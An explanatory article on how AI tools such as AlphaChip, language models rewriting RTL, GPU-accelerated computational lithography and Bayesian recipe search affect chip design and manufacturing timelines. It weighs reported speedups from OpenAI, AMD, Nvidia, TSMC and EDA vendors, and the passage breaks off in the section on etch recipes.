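Google says that AlphaChip has accelerated the TPU design cycle, but doesn't say by how many weeks. The tape-out dates that Goldie and colleagues list give no sign that Google used the tool to release chips more often. Thirteen months passed between the v5e and the v5p, and another 13 between the v5p and Trillium, while the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25. Each design could still have taken less time than the one before, since these intervals measure only the time between tape-outs.

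Most customers of the commercial tools report a better chip. Chuang and Gil list eight designs that benefited from DSO.ai, and seven of them gained lower power, higher frequency or smaller area. The eighth, an embedded processor on an old 16nm process, reached its target twice as fast. Vendors would have good reason to advertise earlier tape-outs if many customers had reported them, so most teams probably kept their schedule and used the extra runs to improve the design.

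Making a chip smaller can still help a factory produce more of them. SK hynix, a memory maker, told Synopsys that DSO.ai had reduced the die size by 5% in one project. About 5% more chips fit on each wafer as a result, so the factory needs fewer wafers for the same output, even if the design team tapes out no sooner.

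## Writing and verifying circuits with language models

Large language models can change a circuit's logic by rewriting existing RTL or writing new RTL from a specification, whereas placement software and tool tuning leave the logic as the engineers wrote it. The models can also write tests and trace errors, which may matter more for the schedule because verification takes about half of project time.

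### How a model improves a circuit

An engineer starts with a working block of RTL code and a goal, such as a smaller area at the same clock speed. The model writes a revision, and a formal tool checks whether it still behaves like the original. If it does, a synthesis tool converts it into gates and estimates its power, performance and area. The model then uses the error report or the estimates to write another revision.

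OpenAI's work with AMD followed this pattern, according to *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an analysis on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). The model rewrote AMD's code in SystemVerilog, a standard language for RTL, and used Synopsys' tools to check and measure each change. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which formal checks it ran or how many versions the model tried.

Synthesis tools already simplify logic automatically, but the RTL fixes much of the circuit's structure, including the position of the registers. A register stores data from one clock cycle to the next, so its position determines how much work the circuit must finish in each cycle. A model that rewrites the RTL can move registers, divide a calculation differently or let two operations share one adder.

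雷峰网 gives the example of a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products. If the circuit adds the products one after another, the signal has to pass through 15 adders. If it adds the products in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it still needs 15 adders, but the signal passes through only four.

The designer also has to decide where to put a register. Placed right after the multiplications, it has to store all 16 products, which take up 256 bits. After two rounds of addition, four sums of 18 bits are left, so a register there stores 72 bits. The smaller register saves area and power, but more of the arithmetic has to fit into the clock cycle before it. A model can write several versions and use the synthesis tool to see which works best at the required clock speed.

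A new version of a circuit is easiest to check if the registers haven't moved, because the formal tool can compare the logic between them piece by piece. If they have moved, the tool has to use sequential equivalence checking, which shows that both versions, starting from a reset, respond correctly to every permitted sequence of inputs. This covers timing as well as values, since a multiplier that delivers its result after one cycle can break a neighbouring circuit that expects it after two.

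Removing a register can also cause faults that ordinary tests rarely trigger. For example, if the next circuit pauses while new data keep arriving, the block may overwrite waiting data that the register would have held. A formal tool searches systematically for such sequences of events, but on a large block it may run out of time before it finds a fault or proves there is none.

This kind of feedback suits language models because they can produce many attempts quickly but often make mistakes. The formal tool rejects wrong versions, so a mistake wastes only some computer time. The tool also usually reports an input sequence on which the two versions differ, which gives the model a specific error to correct. Engineers can run many attempts in parallel and don't have to read the failed ones. In macro placement, by contrast, the program trains on a proxy cost that only loosely predicts the final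 measurements.

The PPA estimates are less dependable than the equivalence check. Synthesis comes before placement and routing, so the wire lengths aren't known yet. Sharing an adder between two distant parts of a block may reduce the number of gates, but the signals have to travel further and pass through extra switches. Part of the saving can then disappear in layout.

### OpenAI's results on Jalapeño and AMD's chips

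OpenAI began using language models on the circuits of Jalapeño, its own AI chip, in early 2025. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), names GPT-4o as the first model used, while 雷峰网 names o3-mini. Both models were old by the time OpenAI published its results on 18 November 2026.

On Jalapeño, the models changed circuits in two places. The vector unit applies one operation to many numbers at once, and the matrix unit multiplies the large tables of numbers that make up most of a language model's arithmetic. The two Chinese reports give these figures from OpenAI's publication:

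| Circuit | Reported gain | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplier in Jalapeño | about 15% less cell area, and one clock cycle instead of two | area measured after synthesis |
| An adder in Jalapeño | about 15% less cell area, still two clock cycles | area measured after synthesis |
| Jalapeño's whole vector unit | about 13% less cell area | OpenAI's estimate |
| Jalapeño's whole matrix unit | about 10% less cell area | OpenAI's estimate |
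| Key blocks of AMD's flagship GPU | up to 14% better PPA | AMD has sent some of the changes for manufacture |
| Key blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU | single-digit percentage gain in PPA | AMD has checked the gains |

凤凰网 reports that OpenAI confirmed the Jalapeño changes during bring-up. Working chips are good evidence that the new circuits function correctly, but weaker evidence of the size of the saving, because that depends on a comparison with an older version that OpenAI presumably never manufactured.

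OpenAI had given a lower figure for the vector unit in August, when Shan and colleagues reported an 8% reduction in the area of the SIMD unit (another name for the vector unit) and the same 10% for the matrix unit. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained the difference. Perhaps the November figure counts only standard cells, while the August figure covers the whole unit, including its memory. A 13% cut in cell area would reduce the whole unit's area by 8% if standard cells filled about 60% of it. But this is only a guess, because the two figures for the matrix unit would then agree only if it consisted almost entirely of standard cells.

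Shan and colleagues add that the new blocks used less power and had better timing, but note that OpenAI did not specify the voltage, temperature and process conditions of the comparison. The team used the saved area to put more computing power on the chip, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The circuit redesign was therefore mainly a gain in quality. OpenAI also credits AI with shortening the design, measurement and verification loops, which would be a gain in time.

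The AMD results are more surprising, because AMD's engineers had already spent years improving the GPU blocks. 雷峰网 notes that even another 1–2% usually takes a great deal of work at that stage. AMD put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacture, which is stronger evidence than the 14% itself, because an error there could force the company to revise the chip and manufacture it again. AMD has put other changes into the files for later versions.

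But the 14% is hard to interpret, because OpenAI hasn't said how much of it comes from power, speed or area, or how it combined them into a single number. The figure is also the largest gain on selected blocks, so the finished GPU won't necessarily be 14% faster.

### A year of progress in under five months

OpenAI also reported that its work with AMD made about a year of engineering progress in less than five months. In *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, Ferreira (2026) summarized this as a year of chip development condensed into under five months, which readers could easily take to mean that AMD will release the GPU seven months early.

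The figure describes how quickly the blocks improved. If AMD's engineers would normally have needed 12 months to improve a block by 14%, they would have gained about 6% in five months, assuming steady progress. With the model's help, they gained 14% in that time. AMD can then tape out a better block on the planned date.

AMD would save seven months only if it were willing to delay the whole GPU until this block had improved by the full 14%, but companies usually set a tape-out date and improve each block as much as they can before then. The year is also OpenAI's own estimate of how fast the work would otherwise have gone, based on a past rate of improvement that the company hasn't published.

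### Designing a processor from a specification

When a model rewrites a block, the old version completely describes what the new one has to do. A new circuit has no earlier version, so the model has to work from a written specification, and its tests can cover only what someone thought to check.

OpenAI tested its models on both kinds of task with two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, a set of processor instructions that anyone may use for free. In one task, the model received the existing RTL and tried to increase the processor's throughput. In the other, it received only a written specification and a template for the external connections, and had to design the processor.

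OpenAI scored 9,881 runs. A design received zero if it failed the functional tests or was more than 16 times the area of the original. The score for the other designs depended on how many instructions per clock cycle the processor completed on programs the model hadn't seen, and on the clock frequency estimated by Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. Both matter because a processor that completes twice as many instructions per cycle is no faster if its clock has to run at half the speed.

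With a budget of about 112,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score for rewriting both processors. On OpenAI's normalized scale, it averaged about 0.75 on Ibex and more than 0.7 on PicoRV32, where it scored about twice as high as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. All five models did better at designing a processor from the specification than at improving the existing one.

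These results show that the models can find faster structures, but they are weak evidence that the models can deliver a product, and they don't show that designing a processor is easier than improving one. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI itself pointed out that a model working from the specification could leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and some additional instructions. The area limit was also so generous that a processor ten times as large as the original could still score well, although few customers would accept it. And the tests used estimated clock frequencies instead of timing measured after routing.

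The start-up Verkor has gone further and taken a processor to a finished layout. Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, completed a RISC-V core called VerCore in 12 hours. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a series of steps and uses other software on its own. Design Conductor designed, built, tested and revised the core without handing over to separate automation tools for each stage.

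devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt* describes an AI agent that designed a processor core from a 219-word specification. The core reached 1.48 GHz in a simulation of a 7nm process. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test of processor cores, which is roughly the performance of a budget Intel Celeron processor from 2010.

Twelve hours is very fast, even for a simple core, but Verkor's speed and timing figures are predictions for a simulated process. A commercial chip also contains many blocks that have to work together, so a company that generates a core overnight still has to verify it as part of the whole chip.

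### Why verification takes so much effort

Circuits have far too many possible inputs to test them all. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion tests per second, trying every pair would take 585 years. Unlike an adder, most circuits have memory, so their output also depends on earlier inputs.

Engineers therefore simulate the circuit on a selection of inputs and compare its output with that of a reference model, a simpler program that computes the correct answer. To judge whether the selection is good enough, they measure coverage. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that the tests have exercised. Functional coverage is the share of situations on a list that the tests have produced, such as a full memory queue receiving another request. The team writes the list, so functional coverage can reach 100% even if the tests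 miss a situation that nobody included.

Formal proof avoids this sampling problem. A proof tool treats the circuit as a set of logical equations and searches for any input sequence that would break a stated rule, such as that two units must never write to the same memory location at once. If the tool proves that no such sequence exists, the rule holds for every input. But engineers have to state the rules correctly, and the search grows rapidly with the number of registers. A block with 100 one-bit registers has up to 2¹⁰⁰ internal states.

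Engineers also have to find the cause of every failed test. The wrong output may appear thousands of clock cycles after the error that caused it, and they have to trace it back through the signals in between. Sometimes the error is in the test rather than the circuit. After each correction, they rerun much of the test collection because the change can cause a fault elsewhere.

Language models can help with most of this work. They can turn a specification into tests, suggest rules for the formal tool, and read through long simulation records for the likely cause of a failure. But if the same model writes both the circuit and its tests, it may misread the specification and make the same mistake in both, so the faulty circuit will pass. Companies usually guard against this by having different engineers write the RTL and the tests, and they would need a similar separation between AI agents.

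### What the commercial agents do

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three largest EDA vendors, all sell AI agents for chip design. Downing (2026) notes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that most of these products build on Nvidia's technology, that the vendors differ in what they mean by "autonomous", and that older tools still check the work of all the agents. In OpenAI's work with AMD, the model likewise proposed changes and established software determined whether they were acceptable.

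The published gains vary widely. Synopsys reports both a 25–40% cut in debugging time and a 50-fold speedup, and the first is probably a better guide to what an ordinary team can expect. Cadence claims that its agents bring a chip to market five times faster, but that figure concerns layout more than verification. I-Connect007's *Siemens Accelerates Integrated Circuit Design and Verification with Agentic AI* reports that Siemens has added agents to Questa One, its verification software.

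Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that the two companies are developing a specialized model to operate EDA tools as an experienced engineer would. GPT-Synopsys would read the reports on timing, area and failed checks, then propose the next version of the circuit. 雷峰网 argues that the model's usefulness will depend on whether it can learn from those reports which ideas to abandon, because long formal proofs and trial layouts use too many resources to run on hopeless candidates.

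Most verification teams already use some AI. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), which uses the same 604-participant survey as the company's main 2026 study, 82.8% said their use had gone beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9% described AI as broadly integrated across their verification work. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimization methods as AI, so the 82.8% can't be read as the share of teams that use language models.

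Participants used AI mainly for debugging, generating tests and analysing coverage. The benefits they reported most often were better productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting suitable data and trusting the results. Cost was not a main obstacle. If engineers have to check each AI-generated explanation by hand, the team loses some of the time the tool saved.

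### First-silicon success and late projects

While AI tools have spread, a smaller share of chip projects have achieved first-silicon success, which means that the first version of the chip is good enough for production. A Siemens EDA executive quoted in Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* put the rate at 32% in 2020, 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024. It fell to 5% in the 2026 survey.

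Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so part of the earlier decline may come from a different mix of people. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same approach and are easier to compare. Siemens counts 320 of the 604 participants in 2026 as working on chips other than FPGAs, so about 16 reported first-silicon success. With a random sample of 320, chance alone would usually shift the result by no more than two or three percentage points, much less than the drop from 14.4% to 5%.

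The sample may still make the industry look worse than it is. An especially large number of participants design processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found that the 2024 decline was particularly sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. Some of the decline could therefore reflect less experienced teams.

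Late projects are common too. The executive quoted by Flaherty said that 75% of projects were behind schedule, but he was presenting his company's new AI verification tools, so he had reason to emphasize the problem. For 2026, Siemens reports only that most projects were behind schedule.

If AI tools were already preventing a large share of respins, first-silicon success should have risen in the survey, unless designs became harder to verify quickly enough to offset the gain. Siemens does report growing complexity, and first-silicon success might have fallen even further without AI. Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, but participants also named firmware, security, power, clocking and timing.

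### What an avoided respin is worth

Jalapeño gives a rough idea of how long a new version of a chip takes to come back from the factory. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI taped it out in November 2025 and had worked with actual chips for three months by late August 2026, so the chips must have arrived about six months after tape-out. That is longer than the 8–12 weeks that Wong and colleagues give for first silicon, but Jalapeño also needed advanced packaging to join it to its memory.

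A respin also includes the work before the new tape-out. The following figures assume one month to find the fault, one month to correct it and repeat verification and layout, and six months to get new packaged chips. For a small fault, they assume the foundry has kept some partly finished wafers and has to change only the upper metal layers, which shortens the whole respin to three months. Writing the RTL takes three months on the critical path.

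| Illustrative improvement | Calendar time saved |
|---|---|
| AI writes the RTL twice as fast | 1.5 months |
| AI writes the RTL instantly | 3 months |
| The team avoids one respin of a few metal layers | 3 months |
| The team avoids one respin with a full set of new masks | 8 months |

Avoiding one full respin saves more than five times as much time as doubling the speed of coding. A verification tool that prevented a full respin in only one project out of five would save about 1.6 months per project on average, slightly more than the faster coding does. But if AI-written RTL contained enough additional errors to cause one extra full respin in every five projects, the delays would cancel out the time saved in coding.

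Doubling the rate of first-silicon success from 5% to 10% would by itself save an average of only about 12 days per project. One project in 20 would avoid its respins, which works out to an average saving of 0.4 months if each of those projects would have needed one eight-month respin. Reducing respins in the other projects could save more time, since Siemens reports that the overwhelming majority of participants needed multiple versions before production. A team that needs two versions instead of three doesn't count as a first-silicon success, but it may still save eight months.

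These savings are upper limits if the company would have made a new version anyway. The second version of Jalapeño, for example, delivers about 25% more performance per watt than the first, according to Shan and colleagues. A company that wants such an improvement before volume production can correct the chip's known faults in the same respin. Better verification then makes that version more likely to be the last, but the company still has to wait for it.

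### Faults that verification still misses

Equivalence checking can't find an error that was already in the original RTL. If the original handles a rare case wrongly, a model that reproduces its behaviour perfectly will reproduce the error too.

The specification can be wrong too. Suppose it calls for a queue that holds 16 requests, but the finished system sometimes sends 20. The RTL can match the specification exactly and pass every test, and the chip will still lose data. More simulation would reveal the problem only if it used realistic traffic. A faster AI agent working from the same specification would still produce the wrong design.

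RTL also describes signals as zeros and ones, while a real chip works with voltages that vary continuously. If thousands of circuits switch on at once, the supply voltage may dip and delay a signal until after the clock edge, causing the chip to fail even though its logic is correct. Engineers look for such problems with separate circuit simulations and power analysis. These checks are especially important for analogue parts such as clock generators and high-speed links, but their models of the manufacturing process may not match the first wafers.

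The hardest faults often lie between parts that work correctly on their own. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes how a product can fail under real operating conditions even when every block is correct, the team has met its coverage goals, formal proofs have succeeded and software starts on an emulator. For example, firmware may put a memory controller to sleep just as a processor core sends it an urgent request. Different teams may have verified the firmware, the controller and the core, each team making its own assumptions about the other parts.

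Faster hardware for running unfinished designs can expose some of these faults before tape-out. Siemens (2026) announced that it and Nvidia had captured trillions of clock cycles within days on a system built from reprogrammable chips. Software simulation would cover far fewer cycles in that time, but a finished chip running at 1 GHz completes a trillion in about 17 minutes. A fault that appears once a day at that speed occurs about once in 86 trillion cycles, so a test of a few trillion would probably miss it.

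## Computational lithography and mask making

After tape-out, the foundry has to turn the layout into masks. It can't copy the layout directly, because the image that reaches the wafer differs from the pattern on the mask. Light diffracts, or spreads out, when it meets a fine pattern, and the optics of the lithography machine catch only part of it, so the finest detail is lost. Corners come out rounded, lines come out too short, and the width of a line depends on how close its neighbours are.

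The shapes on early chips were large compared with the wavelength of the light used to print them, so the mask patterns needed little or no correction. Later machines used deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) to print much narrower lines. The finest layers now need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nm, which causes distortions of its own. For example, the light strikes an EUV mask at an angle, so the raised pattern on the mask casts shadows.

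Computational lithography means calculating backwards from the wanted image to the mask. Vivek Singh, an Nvidia vice-president, told the news site DCD that chipmakers need to "trick light into printing the correct shapes". Nvidia estimates that a typical set of masks takes at least 30 million processor hours, or about 3,400 years on a single processor.

### Optical proximity correction

The standard method is optical proximity correction (OPC). The software cuts the outline of every shape into short segments and moves them until the simulated print matches the layout. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, describe the loop that Nvidia and the Belgian research centre IMEC used in their tests:

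1. The software simulates the image on the wafer and how the light-sensitive resist will respond. The printed edge runs where the exposure crosses a threshold.
2. For each segment, it measures the edge placement error, the distance between the printed edge and the wanted one.
3. It uses this error to propose a new position for the segment, allowing for how strongly the printed edge reacts to a change in the mask.
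4. It checks that the new shapes obey the mask rules, such as the smallest gap that a mask shop can make, and accepts only the moves that do.
5. It simulates the new mask and starts again.

If the end of a line prints 6 nm short, and the printed edge moves 2 nm for every nanometre the mask edge moves (measured at wafer scale), the software extends the line on the mask by 3 nm. But this also changes the light that reaches the next line, which may then need correcting too. Nvidia's AI model was trained on masks that had gone through 16 rounds of correction.

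The simulation in the first step calculates the brightness I at each point on the wafer:

I = Σ λₖ |M ⊗ Φₖ|²

M describes the light leaving the mask, each Φₖ describes one way the optics blur it, and λₖ is the weight of that blur. The symbol ⊗ means the software applies the blur across the whole pattern, repeating the same arithmetic at a huge number of points.

### Inverse lithography and curved masks

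OPC starts from the layout and adjusts its edges. Inverse lithography technology (ILT) treats the whole mask as unknown and searches for the one that prints best. Peng (2024), in *A Tale of Three Trends*, gives the quantity to minimize as

H(φ) = ∬ |F(φ) − ψ|² dx dy

where φ is the mask, F(φ) is the pattern it would print and ψ is the wanted pattern. The software squares the difference at every point and adds up the results. It then works out which small changes to the mask would reduce the total, makes them and repeats the calculation. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that this typically takes about ten times as much computing as OPC.

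The best masks usually have curved shapes, which engineers call curvilinear. Conventional masks are called Manhattan masks because their edges run in only two directions, like Manhattan's streets. Curved shapes became practical with multi-beam writers, machines that draw a mask with many electron beams at once. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative (2020), an industry group, most respondents expected curvilinear shapes to be pervasive on leading-edge production masks by 2023.

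Curvilinear masks are still used mainly for particularly complex areas, and volumes across the industry are relatively low, according to Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*. A speedup for these masks therefore applies to only part of a foundry's current work.

### Graphics processors and learned models

Nvidia's cuLitho gets most of its speed from running the established physics on graphics processors, which can calculate many points of an image at once. But simulating the image typically takes only about half of the run time, so by Amdahl's law even an instant simulation would make optical proximity correction (OPC) only about twice as fast. Nvidia therefore also had to rewrite the code for geometric operations, such as finding neighbouring edges and checking the mask rules, which suit graphics processors less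 well. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues measured an average speedup of 34 times over ordinary processors across 25 test layouts.

A learned model then made the process another 1.7 times as fast, or 57 times as fast overall. The model takes the layout, its simulated image and a map of how the image would react to changes in the mask, and predicts how far each segment should move. OPC starts from this prediction instead of the uncorrected layout and needs half as many rounds. The normal loop still finishes and checks the mask, so a poor prediction should add rounds rather than ruin the mask.

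Other researchers have trained models to produce the finished mask directly. *MorphOPC* (2026) lists several, including DAMO. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues object that such models may work on small samples but fail on full chips, and that many produce shapes that need further clean-up, which takes much of the time saved. Most of the team work for Nvidia and are presenting a rival method, but their objection is plausible because a full chip contains far more varied patterns than a small sample.

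Graphics processors alone give a 34-fold speedup, which cuts a job that takes two weeks (336 hours) on ordinary processors to about ten hours, a saving of 326 hours. Adding the AI model raises the speedup to 57-fold and cuts the job to about six hours, saving another four. These figures exclude the time needed to train the model, although the foundry can reuse it for similar layouts. The 25 layouts covered only 22 square millimetres in total, less than 3% of the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once.

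### From test results to production

The best-known figures come from TSMC's tests. *NVIDIA's 'cuLitho' Computational Lithography Adopted By TSMC and Synopsys For Production Use* (Shilov, 2024) reported speedups of 45 times for curvilinear masks and almost 60 times for Manhattan masks. Nvidia announced that generative AI had doubled the speed of the already accelerated process. Multiplying 60 by two to get a combined speedup of 120 times would probably be wrong, because the similar total of 57 times in the 2026 paper already includes the AI model.

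Nvidia says on its product page that masks that took two weeks can now be processed overnight, and that foundries can produce three to five times as many masks per day. Both figures can be right because a foundry with faster machines can buy fewer of them instead of making more masks. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate that a foundry processing 30 mask layers a day could replace 40,690 conventional servers with 353 GPU systems. This would cut its power use from 37.6 to 2.9 megawatts and its computing cost per layer by a factor of 5.7, but it would still process 30 layers a day. If it kept its old computing budget, it could process 5.7 times as many.

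More recent results from production are lower than the 2024 figures:

- Samsung announced in October 2025 that cuLitho had improved its computational lithography performance 20-fold.
- Buehler-Garcia (2026), in *Scaling Computational Lithography with GPUs & AI*, a Synopsys presentation, also gives a 20-fold speedup, from weeks to two days.
- For TSMC, Nvidia reported the 20–50% gain in cost effectiveness or cycle time mentioned earlier.

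The TSMC figure holds the cost of ownership constant, which probably explains much of the difference. TSMC may also be using some of the added speed for more demanding corrections. If all of the gain went into shorter run times, a two-week job would still take 7 to 11 days.

### The rest of the mask-making timetable

Once the layout is corrected, the mask shop converts it into instructions for the mask writer. This conversion took more than 21 hours on average for masks of the 7–10nm generation, according to a 2017 survey reported in Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends*. Writing a mask took about 12 hours on multi-beam machines, according to the eBeam Initiative's 2020 survey. A Samsung engineer cited in Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* put the writing time for EUV masks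 at 14 to 18 hours.

The shop then develops and etches the pattern, inspects the mask, repairs any defects and checks the repairs. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant on the same panel as Scheid, called inspection and repair the biggest bottleneck in mask making. The surveys don't give a separate duration for them, but the total turnaround in 2017 was almost 12 days. Subtracting data preparation and writing leaves about ten days for everything else, including waiting.

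The table below combines these durations with Nvidia's two-week baseline, assuming the 12 days don't include OPC. It rounds the steps at the mask shop to whole days.

| Step for one advanced mask | Ordinary processors | Overnight computation | With TSMC's 20–50% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the layout | 14 days | 0.5 days | 7–11 days |
| Preparing data for the writer | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
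| Writing | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Etching, inspection, repair and waiting | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Total | 26 days | 12.5 days | 19–23 days |

Even with overnight computation, the mask is ready only about twice as fast. Scheid says that EUV masks take longer, so the total time for the newest processes is probably higher. Halving the ten days for inspection and the other remaining steps would save five days, about as much as TSMC's reported reduction in computation time.

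Faster computation saves about as much time on a whole mask set as on one mask, provided the foundry computes and makes the masks in parallel. The foundry can start processing wafers when the masks for the first layers are ready, and it may not need those for the top metal layers until weeks or months later. Faster computation then brings the first wafers forward by up to 13.5 days, or three to seven days with TSMC's gain.

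A shortage of mask writers can reduce this saving. If a chip needs 20 EUV masks and the shop can reserve two writers for them, writing at 16 hours per mask takes almost a week. Some masks also fail. EUV mask yield was 91% in the 2020 survey, so if failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed at the first attempt is 15%. Remaking a mask requires repeating the writing and inspection, but not OPC.

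A respin with a full set of new masks could also save at most 13.5 days, less than 6% of the eight months assumed earlier. For a three-month respin of a few upper metal layers, 13.5 days would be about 15%, but these layers have larger shapes that need less correction, so the actual saving is probably smaller.

A few days can still matter to customers. Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that many of his customers now worry more about how quickly they get their masks than about cost.

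### Masks and the development of a new node

Nvidia also says that faster mask computation shortens the time it takes to develop a new process node. This is plausible in principle, because the same mask may print a different pattern when engineers change the resist or the etching process. They then have to measure the results, adjust the OPC model and sometimes order new masks.

The share of time this saves depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. If engineers send a wafer through the entire 120-day process, computation, mask making and wafer processing take 146 days, and overnight computation cuts this by 9%. To test a single printing step, they may process only a few layers. If that takes ten days, the cycle falls from 36 days to 22.5, a cut of more than a third. However, test patterns can be much smaller than a full chip, in which case the computation would take less than two weeks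 even without the speedup, and the saving would be smaller.

No good public figure exists for the number of mask revisions a new node needs. Buehler-Garcia's presentation shows 12 to 48 cycles of modelling and calibration for building a lithography model, but most of these may not require a new mask. If a node needed ten revisions one after another, overnight computation would save up to four and a half months, and TSMC's 20–50% gain would save one to two months. The foundry would save less if it tested several masks at once or was waiting for improvements elsewhere in the process. Many process changes, such as a different temperature or gas flow, don't require new masks.

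TSMC's published schedule shows no clear acceleration. N3 entered volume production about three years before N2, and A14 is due about three years after N2. cuLitho may still have been useful, because each new node requires more computation and might otherwise have taken longer, but at most it has helped TSMC keep to its usual pace.

### Using the time for better masks

A foundry can also use the saved computing time to improve accuracy. No wafer is perfectly flat, so some areas are slightly out of focus. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used through-focus correction, which simulates each pattern in focus and slightly out of focus in both directions. If the error in the in-focus image is too large, the software corrects that first. Otherwise, it minimizes the average error of the three images.

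This extra work reduced the total speedup from 57 times to 24 times. A two-week job would therefore take 14 hours instead of six, so it could still run overnight. In return, the depth of focus, the range of focus within which the pattern prints acceptably, grew from 59 to 80 nm on real wafers. The average error in the width of printed features fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nm.

The conventional masks in this comparison didn't have through-focus correction because it would have taken too long on ordinary processors. The improvement therefore comes from the additional correction, which faster computation made practical. A wider depth of focus should raise yield by reducing printing faults, but the team examined patterns in the resist and didn't measure the yield of finished chips.

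Chipmakers face a similar choice with ILT. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025), the industry consultant Jim Wiley argues that using it only on the most difficult spots leaves the rest of the chip average, while using it everywhere would raise yield. If Buehler-Garcia's 20-fold speedup and two-day result describe the same job, that job would take about 40 days on ordinary processors. Few foundries would have delayed a product that long for a better mask. They would more likely have used simpler corrections, so in practice the faster computation would give them a better mask rather than save 38 days.

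But curved masks could lengthen later steps. Germain Fenger of Synopsys, who was on the panel with Scheid and Levinson, said mask shops don't yet agree on how to qualify curved masks. Aki Fujimura, whose company D2S sells software for making such masks, argued that they can be easier to inspect. Sharp corners always come out rounded on a real mask, and an inspection machine may mistake the rounding for a defect. A mask shop can reproduce a suitable curve more exactly.

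ILT may save the most time inside the fab. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, Fenger says ILT can let a manufacturer print with one mask what would otherwise take several. If a chip needs 80 masks and its wafers spend 120 days in the fab, each mask accounts for an average of a day and a half. Eliminating four masks would save about six days on every wafer, even after the product has reached full production.

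## Process recipes and process control

Even with a perfect mask, a wafer comes out right only if every machine has the right settings. Engineers call the settings for one process step a recipe. For an etch, the recipe includes the gas flows, electrical power, pressure, temperature and often the time. Engineers search for the recipe while developing a process. The fab then has to keep producing the same results for years, even as its machines wear and deposits build up inside them.

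AI can reduce the number of experiments needed to get a process ready by improving the search for recipes. Once the process is finished, AI can reduce scrap through better control and may increase output from the same machines by speeding up steps or measurements. These production improvements only indirectly speed up development of the next process.

### Finding a recipe

Many etching machines use a plasma, an electrically charged gas whose ions and reactive molecules cut into the wafer. To make a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, engineers use gases that contain carbon and fluorine. These gases cut the hole but also leave a Teflon-like coating that protects its walls and the mask above. Too much coating can block the hole. Adding oxygen reduces the coating but leaves the walls and mask less protected, so a change that improves one measurement often worsens another.

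In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) studied the search for process recipes at Lam Research, a US company that makes etching and deposition machines. They write that one experiment on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically test only about a hundred recipes out of possibly many trillions. An algorithm that searches for recipes therefore has to learn from very little data, whereas programs that play chess or Go can practise on vast numbers of games.

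The team turned the search into a game on a simulator. Players chose values for 11 settings for etching a hole, and the simulator returned six measurements, such as the etch rate, the width of the hole and the amount of mask left. To win, a player had to bring all six within their limits at the lowest cost. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch for running the machine. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

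Six process engineers with PhDs took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. All six improved quickly at first, then slowed down as they tried to meet every limit at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

Their opponents were three versions of Bayesian optimization, a standard method for problems in which every trial is expensive. It works in a loop:

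1. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested recipe x, the model predicts the distance from the target, μ(x), and the uncertainty of that prediction, σ(x).
2. The algorithm picks the next recipe. The most successful version in the study chose the one with the lowest μ(x) − κσ(x), where κ sets how much the algorithm favours uncertain recipes.
3. The simulator or machine runs the recipe, and the algorithm adds the result to its data.

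Suppose one recipe has a predicted distance of 5 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted distance of 7 with an uncertainty of 4. With κ = 1, the scores are 4 and 3, so the algorithm tries the second recipe, although its predicted result is worse. With κ = 0.5, the scores are 4.5 and 5, so it tries the first.

The algorithms started with no information about etching. Each run began with 32 random recipes, which used at least $32,000 of the $105,000. Kanarik and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times, then gave the algorithms the best engineer's early experiments and a narrower range of settings to search.

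| Who searched | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer alone | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | 13 of 300 runs cost less than $105,000 |
| Engineer, then algorithm, with the earliest handover | 20–43% of runs cost less than $105,000, depending on the algorithm |
| Engineer, then algorithm, with the best algorithm and handover point | median cost of $52,000 |

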